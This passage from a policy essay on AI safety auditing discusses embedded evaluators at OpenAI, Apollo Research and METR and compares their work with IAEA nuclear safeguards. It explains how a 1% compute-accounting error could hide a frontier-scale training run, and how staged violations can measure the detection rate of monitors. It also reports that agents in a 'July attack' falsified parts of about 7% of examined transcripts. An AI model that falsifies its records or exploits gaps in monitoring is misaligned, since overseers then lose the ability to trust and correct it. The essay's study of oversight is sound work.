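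Critics doubt that the assessors will see enough. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four assessors chosen but argues that the terms fall well short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work.

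The rules on publication are better than the rules on access. OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so in its report and explain how that limits the conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw that hackers could exploit, but a licensing authority would need to hear about the flaw immediately.

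### How auditors answer the sceptics

METR wrote that nobody should treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. But METR defended the arrangement, arguing that developers will share more technical detail if they can check that the report does not leak it. It said that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. It also said that informal trials let both sides learn how to work together before the rules become strict. That is a good argument for running trials, but a licensing authority would still need the formal oversight that METR says it did not provide.

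METR's criticism of Anthropic's risk report is better evidence of independence than any contract, because it shows that an auditor can publish an unfavourable verdict even when it depends on the company's invitation. But a developer that expected such a verdict could have declined to invite METR.

Apollo Research responds to the complaint about small teams by narrowing the task. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove in public. Six people may be able to test four claims even if they cannot audit a whole company. Apollo Research agrees with the sceptics that without enough access, resources and influence on decisions, the evaluations "may not amount to much".

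If a company refuses access without an adequate reason, Brundage and colleagues also want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors can. This would make refusing less attractive, but only if somebody acts on the report.

### How AI audits differ from nuclear safeguards

IAEA inspectors can count fuel assemblies to see whether one is missing. Counting can't show an auditor that a set of model weights has been copied, because the original stays in place. It can't track a dangerous capability either, because a capability isn't a quantity that moves from one place to another.

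Compute accounting is the closest equivalent to a plutonium ledger. Auditors compare a developer's records with the amount of work its chips could have done, and a large secret training run should show up as computing time that the records don't account for. Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors at the lower levels to accept the developer's figures without checking them.

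It would also have the same weakness as accounting at a reprocessing plant. Suppose a developer has a million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. They would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year. If the accounts were accurate to within 1%, about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations could go undetected, which is enough to train a model above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶.

AI auditors also have no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium for every state. OpenAI wrote the High and Critical thresholds that its own models have to stay below, and a developer can change a threshold if it decides the threshold was too strict. A developer may also have replaced last year's audited model several times, whereas plutonium that inspectors measured last year has the same properties today.

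In other respects, auditing AI is easier. A developer can record everything an agent does, often with its reasoning, while IAEA cameras of the early 1980s took pictures only at intervals. The records still need protecting, because the agents in the July attack falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators examined. A second auditor can also run the same tests on an identical copy of the model, so the kind of recheck that worked in Gujarat would be easy to arrange.

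Auditors can stage violations to measure how often a developer's monitors detect them. If a team staged 200 violations and the monitors caught 180, the authority could put the probability of detection at about 90%. The IAEA could not calculate such a figure for plants that relied partly on cameras and seals. But this estimate would apply only to the kinds of violation the team had thought of, and only until the developer changed the model or the monitors.
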